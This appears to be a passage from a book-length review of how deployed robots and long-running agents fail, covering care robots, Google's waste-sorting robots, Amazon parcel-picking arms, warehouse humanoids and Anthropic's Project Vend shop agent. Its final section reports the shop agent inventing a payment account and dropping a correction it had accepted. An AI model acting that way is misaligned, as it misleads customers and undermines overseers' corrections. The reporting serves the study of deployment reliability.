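| What residents reported | What the replay or follow-up revealed | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stood motionless in the middle of the room | The resident was standing between the robot and its dock | Asked the resident to step aside, and explained this to others |
| The robot had been moving while the resident was out | The resident had come home briefly, which triggered a visit, and left again | Explained the sequence of events |
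| The robot was switched off in the middle of the room | It had lost contact with its dock, failed to dock in the dark and shut down to protect its battery | Tested a motion-activated light for the dock, but the pandemic prevented installation |
| The robot "had gone insane" | It had asked a random memory question, such as what a neighbour on the bus had worn | Dropped this type of question |
| The robot made an impossible request | It had asked people to weigh themselves before breakfast in pyjamas, without knowing whether they had eaten or dressed | Shortened the request |

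The residents were right that something strange had happened, but they could not tell a fault from normal operation. The technicians' data would have shown a robot correctly waiting for a clear path, or correctly asking a question that clinicians had approved, but not that a resident was worried or annoyed. The robot in Barcelona "had gone mad" because it ignored commands, and the one in the flat "had gone insane" while working as designed. Telling these two cases apart requires both the complaint and the robot's data.

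After the night-time incidents, the team stopped the robots from talking or starting ordinary visits at night. A robot whose battery ran low at night switched itself off without waking anybody. During the day, it tried several times to dock and, if it failed, sent what the team called a "last wish" message to report the problem. The robots also began checking the internet connection and cancelled a visit if it was down. Emergencies still had to override the night-time rule, so a false call for help could too. The team therefore updated the microphones between the two rounds to reduce false alarms.

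In Erfurt, the researchers telephoned each participant in the early evening from the second day to the fifth and asked a set list of questions, rather than waiting for complaints. These calls can reveal annoyances too small for anyone to report unprompted, but they would be hard to keep up for hundreds of robots. Gross and colleagues say that longer trials will need a support system with less remote work.

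### Who does the work

Care robots still needed support staff despite remote monitoring. In *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects*, Luperto, Monroy and colleagues describe a support team for MoveCare with a clinician and a technician in each country. Residents called the clinician first. Problems the technician could not solve went to the University of Milan, which had assembled the system. A shared log of major issues let the team deal with recurring faults faster.

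Setting up one flat took two people about half a day, followed by two training sessions of one to two hours each. The researchers warn others not to underestimate this overhead. In Spain, outside contractors who had not helped build the system ran the study. They used the monitoring website to learn how the system worked as well as to supervise it.

The residents did much of the physical work. Luperto and colleagues report that when a robot lost its position, most of the time it could not recover on its own and had to ask the resident for help. If that is true of the 455 recorded cases, the robots made at least 228 requests, or nearly two a week in each flat. The CoBots were also designed to rely on help, but from office workers who were often taking the lift anyway. In the flats, the robots relied on the older people living alone whom they were there to assist.

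Most participants in Erfurt didn't mind when the robot got confused and asked for help. They were amused and joked about its "stupidities". Gross and colleagues suggest that looking after it kept people mentally active. That is plausible for a week, but they add that most participants were patient, comfortable with technology and keen for the project to succeed. The Italian man whom the robot woke twice also stayed in the study, and afterwards gave it top marks for how safe he felt while it moved around.

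His rating was typical. The median score for feeling safe was 5 out of 5, even though the robots kept getting lost. The median for help with everyday tasks was only 2, although the researchers thought people might have misunderstood this question. Failure counts are therefore a poor guide to whether people feel safe with a robot or find it useful, and vice versa.

During the 2020 lockdown in Italy and Spain, technicians could not enter the flats. The participants agreed to continue, and remote support was enough to finish the study. One woman kept her robot for two more months and called it a great support in a difficult time. Remote support worked because someone in each flat could push the robot and answer the phone.

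Monitoring data and user reports can both stop when a robot is having problems. A flat with a bad connection was more likely to have problems, and it was also harder to monitor because the data travelled over the internet. The team learned only later that a poor connection had caused the complaints of the participant who dropped out. People who have given up on a robot also have little reason to report its faults. A team that hears nothing from a flat for a week should call, as the researchers in Erfurt did every evening. In Barcelona, someone could also have asked the caregiver each week how many hours she had spent on the robot.

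## Google's waste-sorting robots in office buildings

In the deployments so far, engineers wrote most of a robot's behaviour, and learning adjusted details such as its route or timetable. Google's waste-sorting robots learned their main task, and their developers kept replacing the learned behaviour with newer versions. *Deep RL at Scale* (Herzog, Rao and colleagues, 2023) reports on 23 robots that served 30 waste stations in three office buildings and visited them 3,803 times during a 24-month project.

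Everyday Robots, a team at Google's parent company Alphabet, ran the project with Google's robotics researchers. Each waste station had three bins, for recycling, compost and landfill. Office workers with no connection to the project threw their rubbish away as usual, sometimes into the wrong bin. Each robot had a wheeled base, one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera. It drove to a station and tried to move the misplaced objects to the right bins.

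### How the robots learned to sort

Roboticists call the software that turns camera images into movements a policy. The team trained the sorting policy with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, gets a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. A trial scored 1 if the robot moved a misplaced object to the correct bin and then ended the trial, and 0 otherwise.

From many trials, a neural network learned to estimate Q(s, a), the chance of eventually succeeding if the robot makes movement a in situation s. Training pushes the estimates towards

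Q(s, a) = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

where r is the score for this step, s′ the next situation, a′ a movement the robot could make there, and γ a factor that can make later success count for less. Suppose a robot holding a can above the recycling bin succeeds 90% of the time. A grasp that reliably leads to that position then gets a value close to 90%, although the score comes only at the end. The STRANDS route planner used a similar formula, but it worked with a short list of map points and counted successes between them. Nobody can list every possible arrangement of rubbish in a bin, so here the network has to estimate the chances from images.

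The software chose the next movement about once a second. It drew 128 random candidates, estimated the chance of success for each, kept the best 13, drew new candidates similar to those, and used the best one.

### From simulation to the offices and back

A robot that moves at random almost never sorts anything, so it has few successes to learn from. The team therefore started with a hand-written script that lifted an object of any kind in about 20% of attempts. The team ran the script on real robots and in simulation, where a separate neural network made the images look more realistic. The robots then learned 15 tasks together, from picking up any object to sorting correctly, and successes at the easier tasks led to successes at the harder ones.

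Early versions of the simulation also treated crisp packets as rigid objects, which made flat ones almost impossible to pick up. The policy therefore learned to end the trial as soon as it encountered one, even a real one that the robot could have picked up by pressing down and pinching. The team fixed this by simulating packets that bend.

After simulation, 20 robots practiced in a room with 20 waste stations, where people filled the bins and reshuffled the contents several times a day. In four months the robots completed 540,000 practice trials, or about 4,500 a day. They completed only 32,500 trials in the offices, about 6% of the total, partly because the pandemic kept people at home. The full training set contained 9,527 hours of robot experience, about a minute per trial.

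Each cycle covered about a week of robot work. The team then trained a new policy on that week's trials and all the earlier ones, and sent that policy to the robots. Training produced many intermediate versions, and the team picked the most promising using a score calculated from recorded trials. In the practice-room experiments, a new policy took over data collection only if it performed better than the previous one.

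The team also rebuilt common office scenes in the practice room. There, the robots could try sorting a particular mixture of rubbish hundreds of times, even if it might turn up only once in an office.

This took a lot of human work. People looked at images from the practice-room trials and marked each trial a success or failure. The team also used 30,000 labelled images to train a vision system, which placed a coloured dot on each misplaced object to show which bin it belonged in.

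The training system could itself cause a bad update. If the supply of trials slowed because some computers had failed, the network could fit the few remaining trials too closely. To prevent this, the team allowed each sample to be reused at most 40 times and paused training whenever fewer than 500 samples were available.

### A fixed test made from office waste

The contents of the office bins changed from day to day, so a higher score one week could just mean that the rubbish was easier to sort. To compare policies on equal terms, the team recreated nine difficult scenes from the offices in the practice room. Each scene specifies how many objects of each kind start in each bin, but not their exact positions. In one, the recycling bin holds a bottle, the compost bin a paper cup and a bottle, and the landfill bin two clear cups and a disposable bowl, so four of the six objects are in the wrong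 bin. Another three scenes included objects that the robots had never handled in training, such as a banana and a keyboard.

The full evaluation had 4,800 trials on 240 arrangements of waste. These were probably repeated set-ups of the 12 scenes, with 20 attempts at each. On the nine main scenes, the best design sorted 84.35% of the misplaced objects.

| Version | Misplaced objects sorted |
|---|---|
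| Full design | 84.35% |
| Improved hand-written script, no learning | 71% |
| No memory of earlier images | 69.57% |
| Trained only in simulation | 67.39% |
| No coloured dots from the vision system | 58.7% |
| Trained only in simulation, from a poor starting policy | 45.66% |

Performance rose steadily as the team added real-world data. In the three scenes with unfamiliar objects, it improved most when the team went from half the data to all of it, so the benefit of adding data had not obviously levelled off.

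Only the large differences in the table are convincing. The scores of the four weaker learned versions correspond almost exactly to 32, 31, 27 and 21 objects out of 46, which suggests that one round of the nine scenes contained 46 misplaced objects. Herzog and colleagues describe two rounds per test, which would make 92 objects. A score near 70% then has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the test can't rank the three versions between 67% and 71%. The same problem affects any rule that keeps a new policy if it scores higher. Two equally good policies will rarely get exactly the same score, so some apparent improvements will be due to chance.

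A robot also had up to 20 attempts per scene, or about four for each misplaced object, so the 84.35% is not the success rate of a single attempt. As with the STRANDS robots' recoveries, a policy could start to need more attempts without sorting fewer objects.

The robots had also practised with the same kinds of objects in different numbers and arrangements, so the 84.35% measures how well they handled familiar kinds of waste in new arrangements.

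### Why results were lower in the offices

A learned policy tends to perform worse in conditions that differ from its training data, a problem known as distribution shift. Waste sorting is prone to this because people keep throwing away new things. In the offices, the robots encountered glass bottles, spilled liquids, old food, tiny scraps of paper and keyboard packaging too large for the gripper. Some bins were overflowing or so tightly packed that the robots could hardly grasp anything. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) argues that such surprises are unavoidable in everyday surroundings, however much training data a policy has.

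Distribution shift is different from drift in the robot's behaviour. A policy can stay the same all week and still sort less waste because the contents of the bins have changed. A persistent agent's performance can also drop when its users start giving it a new kind of work.

The team measured the office results by weight. If a station starts with 1 kg of misplaced waste and 610 g is still in the wrong bins when the robot leaves, contamination has fallen by 39%.

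| Period | Days | Station visits | Reduction in contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 to February 2022 | 160 | 51 | 52% |
| November 2021 to April 2022 | 165 | 15 | 53% |
| May to August 2022 | 104 | 277 | 39% |

According to the paper's summary, the robots reduced contamination by "up to 53%". That figure comes from 15 visits, about one every 11 days, when the offices were unusually quiet. More than 80% of the visits in the table took place in the busiest period, when the reduction was 39%. Weighting the three results by number of visits gives about 42%. Google's own summary, *Robotic deep RL at scale* (Levine and Herzog, 2023), gives a range of 40% to 50%, which is closer to the typical result but still excludes the 39% from the busiest period.

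The table also covers only 343 of the 3,803 visits. Herzog and colleagues do not explain why the rest are missing, so it is unclear how representative the 343 are.

The 84.35% and the 53% can't be compared directly, because the first is measured by number of objects and the second by weight. Suppose a station contains nine misplaced objects, a 400 g glass bottle and eight 5 g napkins. A robot that moves all the napkins but leaves the bottle has sorted 89% of the objects but reduced contamination by only 9%. The test scenes also left out some of the objects that caused the most trouble in the offices.

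In *Introducing the Everyday Robot Project*, Brøndmo (2019) reported that robots in an earlier trial had cut waste contamination in the team's offices from 20% to less than 5%. But Brøndmo, who led the team, did not give the number of visits or say how contamination was measured, so the later results, though less impressive, are better evidence of what the robots could do.

### Separating a worse policy from harder waste

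Herzog and colleagues attribute the fall from 53% to 39% to the return of office workers, who brought more varied waste. In an experiment that supports this, they set up a test scene at one waste station in each building. The robots succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 92.7% in the practice room, so moving to a real office made almost no difference when the waste was the same.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The first two periods overlap, so they probably come from different buildings, and the third may come from yet another. The paper also does not report which policy version the robots used in each period.

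An operator who saw only the office figures might have blamed the latest update and gone back to an older policy. Running both versions on the recreated scenes would have been a better test. If the new version still did as well as the old one there, the waste would be the more likely cause. Engineers could use the same kind of comparison before changing the language model behind a persistent agent. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a worked example in which engineers compare a retrained policy for opening drawers with the frozen previous version. They use drawers that the policy has not trained on, both at the site where it failed and at other sites.

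The recreated scenes contain only the kinds of waste that someone has already noticed and chosen to include, so they can't show how the robots handle other kinds. The team periodically updated its practice scenes to match what the robots were finding in the offices, which keeps practice relevant. But replacing old scenes in a test set makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones. It would be safer to keep the old scenes and report results on the new ones separately.

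Worn hardware is also easy to miss. Tests on the practice-room robots will not reveal a worn gripper on a robot in an office. To find such wear, the team could have repeated its test scene in each building every month and compared the results. If the practice-room grippers wear down, a new policy may look worse than the old one did a month earlier, even if the policy itself is no worse. Testing both policies on the same robots on the same day avoids this problem.

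### Failures and human help

Herzog and colleagues do not report how many interventions, hardware faults or collisions occurred in the offices, so nobody can calculate a mean time between interventions or compare the robots' reliability with that of the CoBots or the STRANDS robots. They had a rule for accepting new policies, which would have helped if a new one was worse than the last, but they report no such case and do not say how often, if ever, they rejected a version.

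The policy could not override the robots' safety limits. The software kept the gripper within a box-shaped space around the bins and the base within a rectangle in front of them. It stopped a movement before any part of the robot except the fingers would hit something the depth sensors had detected. All motion stopped if the force at the wrist exceeded 7 newtons, roughly the weight of a 700 g object. These limits stayed the same when the team replaced the policy, so a bad update could still make sorting worse but was less likely to damage the robot or the station.

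### Later deployments of learned robots

*Everyday Robots Are (Slowly) Leaving the Lab* (Brøndmo, 2021) reports that by November 2021 the team had more than 100 prototypes working around its offices. Some wiped café tables or opened meeting-room doors. Alphabet ended the programme a little over a year later. *Everyday Robots*, a page by X, the Alphabet lab where the team began, says that the technology moved into Google DeepMind's robotics work in January 2023. Axios' *The slow road to smart robots* (2024) says that Alphabet had "scuttled" a seven-year effort. Neither account links the decision to the sorting results.

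Google kept using robots in offices to collect data. *AutoRT* (2024) describes 53 robots that carried out 77,000 trials in four buildings over about seven months, with more than 20 running at once at peak. Each person supervised three to five robots, or up to eight if the robots stayed in one place. The seven months are therefore the length of the project, not the time a robot worked unsupervised.

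*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (Grannen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, much shorter deployment with a more complete record. A robot in a university library worked four hours a day on ten days, photographing shelves and identifying the books. It needed 26 interventions, mostly to put it back in the middle of an aisle, and 12 of them came on the seventh day. The shelves that day were three levels high instead of seven, which probably made it harder for the laser to locate them. The next day the robot needed only two interventions, so a trend line drawn on day seven would have wrongly suggested a steady decline.

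The library robot also supplied training data for the model that read the book spines. The software compared each reading with the library's catalogue and kept 5,019 of 8,232 images. After retraining, the model's accuracy on 71 separate images rose from 32.4% to 71.8%, and most of the gain came from the first hour and a half of data. The catalogue check was useful, but it removed images that the model had read badly, so the books that were hardest to read were probably the least likely to enter the training data.

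Newer systems learn faster, but we can't learn much about long deployments from the published tests. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) updated a shared policy while 16 robots restocked shelves, made drinks and packed shoes. The policy reached an average score of 95%, but each training run lasted only four hours. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 review, finds that companies use robots commercially for navigation tasks such as deliveries, but not for most industrial and household work.

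*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that in a fleet of 96 robots, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours per robot. The rest of the fleet kept working, and faults took up only 1.3% of total robot time. Learning from the fleet's own trials raised success at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The researchers ran the final tests on two robots that had supplied none of the training data, so the policy could not have learned those machines' peculiarities. People still had to label each trial as a success or failure and reset the workspace.

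## Package-picking arms and humanoid robots in warehouses

Amazon's Robin ("robot induction") arms take parcels one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt, scan them and set them on small wheeled robots, which carry them to the right drop point. Like Google's waste-sorting robots, the arms use a learned model to help choose their movements, but they handle millions of parcels a day, enough to measure differences that could not be detected in a small deployment.

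*Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that robot arms succeeded in 98% of picks in an evaluation covering more than 200 million parcels. The researchers work for Amazon, so this is a company figure. The fleet handled up to 5 million parcels a day, and at that rate a 2% failure rate means 100,000 failed picks a day.

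A pick can fail in three ways. In a planning failure, the software finds no pick that the arm could make without hitting something or reaching too far. In a holding failure, the arm drops the parcel. In a multi-pick failure, it lifts two or more parcels at once. If a dropped parcel lands back on the belt, the arm only has to try again, but a parcel that falls off the belt may block the arm's work area, and a person has to remove it.

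### From camera image to pick

A camera above the belt photographs the pile, and a neural network outlines each visible parcel and labels its material. The software then generates candidate picks, each consisting of a contact point, an angle for the gripper, and a choice of which of its eight suction cups to switch on. According to Li, Keipour and colleagues (2023), in *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation*, the software fits the largest possible ellipse inside each outline and looks up a set of ready-made picks for an ellipse of that size. It replaces any that fail a quick collision check with random ones.

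For each possible pick, the software calculates a list of features. The most useful include the parcel's height, how flat its surface is, how many cups will be active, and how squarely they will meet the surface. Other features describe the neighbouring parcels and which of them lie on top. The camera can't show how heavy a parcel is or where the weight sits inside it.

A learned predictor uses decision trees to estimate the chance of success from the features. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the features that ends in a number. Training adds the trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The software adds up the trees' numbers and converts the total z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). One version averaged five such models, with 6,776 trees in total. Even this version is much faster than a typical image network, and engineers can check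 which features matter.

The software ranks the parcels by their best pick, then ranks the picks on each parcel. Finally, a feasibility filter checks whether the arm can reach the point without a collision. These checks are too slow to run on every candidate, so the software works down the list and carries out the first pick that passes. If none passes, the belt brings the next pile.

The filter is necessary because the predictor learns only from picks that an arm has made. It has no data on impossible picks and may give them high scores. The ranking also ignores earlier attempts, so if a pick fails and the parcel doesn't move, the arm may well try the same pick again.

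### Comparing rankings at the same time

Before they had the predictor, engineers ranked parcels by hand-written rules, such as taking the highest parcel first or starting with those that had nothing on top of them. They judged each new rule by comparing results before and after the change. Li and colleagues warn that such comparisons are prone to bias and can't reliably identify the better method when both succeed more than 90% of the time. The comparison of two localisation methods used on the CoBots in different years had the same weakness.

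To avoid it, the team ran six methods across the fleet at once, with about 1.16 million picks each. Four of the methods form a simple comparison.

| How the software ranked parcels | Picks near the parcel's centre | Picks anywhere on the parcel |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on top first, then the highest | 92.28% | 90.57% |
| Learned predictor | 93.73% | 93.10% |

For picks near the centre, the predictor reduced failures by 19%. The other two methods were ranking by height alone (92.24%) and using the predictor only to break ties between equally unobstructed parcels (92.78%). If the picks were independent, chance would move each figure by only a few hundredths of a percentage point with this many picks. The gain from the predictor is far larger than that, but the difference between the two hand-written rules is too small to show which is better.

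In another test, of about 180,000 picks, the tie-breaking version raised success from 95.02% to 96.20%. The learned system's success rates of 98%, 96.2% and 93.7% are not evidence of a decline, because they come from different tests with different rules about where the arm could grip. Li and colleagues do not fully explain the gaps between these figures, and only the differences within each test are informative.

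### Extra failures in the training data

Most picks succeed, so a random sample of past picks would contain few failures to learn from. The team therefore included failures at a higher rate than they occurred. The main training set has 394,872 picks, of which 59,646 (15.1%) are failures. In a test set of about 60,000 picks, 5.6% were failures.

If 5.6% was also the usual failure rate in the warehouses, this oversampling roughly triples the odds of failure in the training data (the chance that a pick fails divided by the chance it succeeds). A model that fits that data well will then overestimate the risk of every pick.

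| Real chance of failure | Chance according to the model |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3% |
| 5% | 14% |
| 20% | 43% |

The error doesn't change the ranking of the picks, so the arm still chooses the same one. It matters when someone uses the scores as real probabilities, for example to call a person whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10%. With uncorrected scores, that rule would send people to some parcels whose real risk is under 4%. Dividing the predicted odds by three would correct this, provided the team sampled failures of all types equally. A classifier trained to find rare mistakes in a persistent agent's logs needs the same kind of correction if its training examples include a higher share of mistakes than the logs do.

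Li and colleagues compare models by AUC (area under the curve), which oversampling doesn't distort. AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful pick above a randomly chosen failed one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because a model that always predicted success would be right on more than 94% of picks.

### Learning from random picks

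The arms' original rules favoured picks near the centre of a parcel, so the records contained few other picks. But if a neighbouring parcel or the side of the conveyor blocks the centre, the arm has to grip the parcel elsewhere, and the predictor has little data on those picks. The care-home robot in Vienna faced the same choice between exploring and exploiting in deciding which places to visit.

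The team replaced about 41,000 examples, roughly a tenth of the main training set, with picks at random positions, still weighted towards the centre. On a test set of these more unusual random picks, the predictor's AUC rose from 0.802 to 0.848. On ordinary picks near the centre, it hardly changed, from 0.755 to 0.758. The training set stayed the same size, so a larger data set can't explain the improvement.

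Allowing random picks anywhere on the parcel led to 17 more failures per 1,000 picks under the hand-written rules, but only six more with the learned predictor, because the software could reject the worst candidates. This filtering also makes exploration less thorough, because the arm will rarely try a pick that the predictor wrongly scores low.

### Old training data against recent data

Li and colleagues tested whether a predictor goes out of date by training one on older picks and evaluating it on the same two test sets. The ranges in brackets are their confidence intervals.

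| Training data | Number of picks | AUC on picks near the centre | AUC on random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, near the centre | About 230,000 | 0.725 (0.717–0.732) | 0.807 (0.799–0.815) |
| Recent, near the centre | About 395,000 | 0.755 (0.748–0.761) | 0.802 (0.792–0.810) |
| Recent, with random picks | About 395,000 | 0.758 (0.752–0.765) | 0.848 (0.840–0.855) |

The paper's conclusion that more recent data improves the model holds for picks near the centre, where the AUC rose by 0.03. On random picks, the recent model did better than the old one only when random picks were added to its training data.

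Even the gain near the centre may not come from newer data, because the recent set is also about 70% larger. Training a third model on 230,000 picks drawn at random from the recent set would have separated the effect of age from the effect of size. Li and colleagues also don't say how far apart the two periods were, so you can't calculate how fast a predictor loses accuracy, if it does.

They also don't report how well the old model did on picks from its own time. If its AUC fell from 0.755 on those picks to 0.725 on the newer ones, something in the warehouses had changed, but if it was 0.725 on both, the old model was simply weaker. Without that figure, the comparison supports retraining on recent data but isn't evidence of drift.

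If conditions did change, the mix of parcels may have shifted, perhaps towards soft bags, or the data may have come from different warehouses, since the arms' surroundings vary between sites. Grippers also changed during the deployment. Each of these would be a distribution shift like the one that lowered the waste-sorting results in busy offices, and each calls for a different response. The records include the station, arm type and gripper type, so the team could have limited its comparison of the old and recent models to stations where the hardware had stayed the same. A gap that remained at those stations would suggest that the parcels had changed.

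### Worn suction cups

Li and colleagues found that a sizeable share of the predictor's mistakes came from hardware problems such as worn or faulty suction cups. None of the features describes the condition of the cups, so the predictor gives the same score to a pick with new cups as to one with cracked ones. More training data of the same kind would not fix this.

The researchers planned to use the problem to monitor the fleet's health. They do not describe the procedure, but a simple version would compare each arm's failures with the predicted number. Suppose the corrected scores predict 50 failures in an arm's next 1,000 picks, but 80 occur. The difference due to chance would usually be no more than about 14, so somebody should inspect the cups. The prediction already accounts for the parcels this arm received, so a difficult batch is a less likely explanation than it would be with a plain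 failure count.

The method depends on correcting for the extra failures in the training data. If every pick had a real 5% risk of failure, the uncorrected scores would predict about 136 failures, and an arm with 80 would appear to be doing unusually well.

Retraining can also hide wear. If the new training data comes from arms with worn cups, the retrained predictor predicts more failures, and the gap between prediction and result closes even though the cups are still worn. An operator could prevent this by keeping an old version of the predictor for monitoring and using the new one to choose picks.

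*Physical AI* points out that a rising fleet average can also hide a decline on one version of a gripper. For example, if the success rate rises from 95% to 96% on nine-tenths of the arms and falls from 95% to 90% on the rest, the fleet average still rises to 95.4%. The book recommends approving a model only together with the hardware, control software and calibration that engineers tested it with, and running supervised trials on each supported hardware version first. If an update goes wrong, operators restore the whole earlier combination and run a physical test before the robot returns to work.

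### Adjusting picks as well as ranking them

The 2023 predictor could only choose among the candidates it received. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2025) adds software that moves and rotates each candidate to make it more likely to succeed.

The team made slightly shifted copies of 1,000 real picks. The existing predictor scored each original and its copies, and each training example gave the direction from the worse pick to the better one. The team used about 22,000 of these examples to train three small models to predict how far to move a pick along the belt, how far to move it across the belt, and how much to rotate it. The software can repeat the adjustment two or three times.

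Any method that searches for high scores may find picks that the predictor overrates, so the physical test is important. The team made a million picks with the new software and a million without it, in test cells built to resemble the warehouse. A separate perception system detected whether each parcel had reached its destination.

| Type of failure | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
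| Parcel not transferred | 2.23% | 1.80% |
| No feasible pick | 4.49% | 4.48% |
| Several parcels at once | 0.84% | 0.89% |

The paper's summary reports a 20% reduction in failures compared with a heuristic baseline. That baseline chose its candidates by rules but already ranked them with a learned predictor, so the gain adds to the earlier improvement. The 20% figure applies only to parcels that the arm failed to transfer. If the three failure rates can be added, total failures fell from 7.56% to 7.17%, a relative drop of about 5%.

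The predictor had learned only from missed parcels, which explains why the adjustment did nothing for piles with no feasible pick. Li and colleagues suggest that the small rise in multi-picks could be a side effect of a better grip, because a gripper that holds more firmly may also lift a neighbouring parcel. The rise is about 500 extra multi-picks per million, compared with about 4,300 fewer missed parcels. That is probably a good trade-off, but a team that logged only missed parcels would not see the extra multi-picks.

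Two million picks are enough to measure a small improvement, but Li and colleagues don't report how long the test ran or how performance changed over time. They also don't count the parcels that fell off the belt and needed human help. The result therefore provides little evidence about long-term reliability.

Amazon has also tried richer models. In the 2023 tests, a network that used only images of the parcels scored an AUC of just 0.570 on picks near the centre. By 2025, a model that combined several types of input could outperform the decision trees at picking individual items, according to Li and colleagues. That model still relies on hand-written rules to suggest the picks, according to the paper that describes it, *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025).

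### Monitoring a working line

*Eluna* (2026) describes a language-model agent that checks a warehouse's robotic conveyor system against a written 63-step procedure. The agent reads live performance figures, compares them with set limits and decides whether to alert staff or request maintenance. Speed matters because one faulty station can hold up the main conveyor and slow the whole warehouse within minutes.

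At one warehouse the agent processed about 8,000 triggers, which led to 3,435 process alerts and 1,078 maintenance tickets. Experts who reviewed its work found that it had followed the procedure correctly and traced the remaining errors to gaps in the procedure and bad incoming data. But such a review can't find faults that didn't set off a trigger. The published counts also don't show how many of the tickets led a technician to a real fault.

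The factory soldering robot in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) has separate detectors for wrong cables, foreign objects, motors of the wrong size, poor lighting and failed solder joints. A worker also inspects the finished motors when unloading them every 12 to 15 minutes. This adds little work because the worker has to be there anyway, and it can catch faults that none of the detectors covers.

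### Digit at a GXO warehouse

Humanoid robots have been used in warehouses for much less time than fixed arms, and their makers publish less about them. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, is a two-legged robot about 1.75 m tall. It lifts plastic totes off mobile robots and puts them on conveyors at a warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, run by the logistics company GXO. A pilot began there in late 2023 and a commercial contract followed in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026).

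Agility Robotics published *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* (2025) in November 2025. If the count began with the contract and the robots worked every weekday, 100,000 totes is roughly 260 a day for the whole site. GXO still gave the figure as "more than 100,000" in October 2026, so the public numbers don't show how many totes Digit moved in the eleven months between.

Agility Robotics also reports more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The company gives no breakdown by site or robot, so the total, like MoveCare's 130 weeks, doesn't show how long any one robot ran.

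Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an analysis on an investment website, lists three robots at GXO and an accuracy of about 98% "while on-task". Both figures come from Agility, which makes the robot, Digit. The accuracy figure leaves out the time when a robot is waiting, broken or restarting. Nobody has published Digit's uptime, its totes per hour or the share of tasks that needed a person, so it is impossible to calculate the autonomy percentage (A%) or the mean time between interventions.

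Crowe reported that Digit did not work with or near people at Flowery Branch. Passers-by could not give it the casual help that the CoBots relied on, so any help had to come from staff.

Peachey (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses* that GXO plans to use Digit at two more US warehouses. GXO has seen the internal figures, so its decision to expand is better evidence of usefulness than a press release from the manufacturer, although its chief executive has also said that the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids. The new sites will start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and later move to Digit 5, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Unless the companies keep separate records for the two models, a change in performance after the switch will be hard to interpret.

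### Figure's robots at a BMW plant

A trial in a car factory has a fuller public record. Two Figure 02 humanoids took part in an 11-month pilot at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina (Assembly Magazine, 2025). They placed sheet-metal parts on a fixture for other robots to weld. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the manufacturer Figure's own account, reports more than 1,250 hours of running time, more than 90,000 parts, and ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday.

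At ten hours a shift, 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. This fits Figure's mention of "six months of daily runtime" and suggests that much of the 11 months went to testing and preparation.

| | Figure's target | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Time per cycle | 84 seconds, including 37 for loading | None |
| Cycles with all three parts placed correctly | More than 99% per shift | None |
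| Times a person had to pause or reset the robot | None per shift | None |

The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts is 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the target of 84 seconds each. The robots ran for 1,250 hours, an average of 150 seconds per cycle. They may have worked more slowly than the target or spent much of the time waiting for the production line.

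The two reliability targets are also hard to meet together. A ten-hour shift fits more than 400 cycles, so 99% accuracy still allows about four bad ones. To finish the shift without an intervention, the robot would have to correct its own misplaced parts or leave them for someone further down the line, whose work would not count as an intervention under Figure's definition. Figure says it logged every intervention, so it could publish the results.

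The forearm was the part that failed most often. It had to fit a wrist that moved in three directions, electronics and cables into a small space that got hot. Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" overall. For its next model, Figure 03, the company removed the moving cables and the circuit board that passed signals to the wrist, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer. Fewer parts should mean fewer failures, but Figure has not published a failure rate for either design.

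## Language-model agents that run for weeks

Project Vend is one of the best-documented deployments of a persistent agent. The AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, had one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Neither company published a count of interventions, but both described failures in much more detail than the makers of warehouse humanoids have.

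### A month in charge of a shop

The first phase lasted about a month in early 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for self-checkout. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as the wholesaler. The shop's full history would not have fit in the model's context window, so the agent kept notes on things such as its cash balance.

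The agent was told to make a profit, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, orders for metal cubes rose quickly, and the agent quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when the agent bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

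The agent did not stick to corrections. One employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff because staff made up about 99% of the customers. The agent agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It may not have saved the plan in its notes, or customers may have talked it out of the plan. Anthropic calls memory a substantial challenge in this phase and also suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it give in too easily. Better notes would solve the memory problem but probably not the tendency to give in.

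### A false belief that ended with another one

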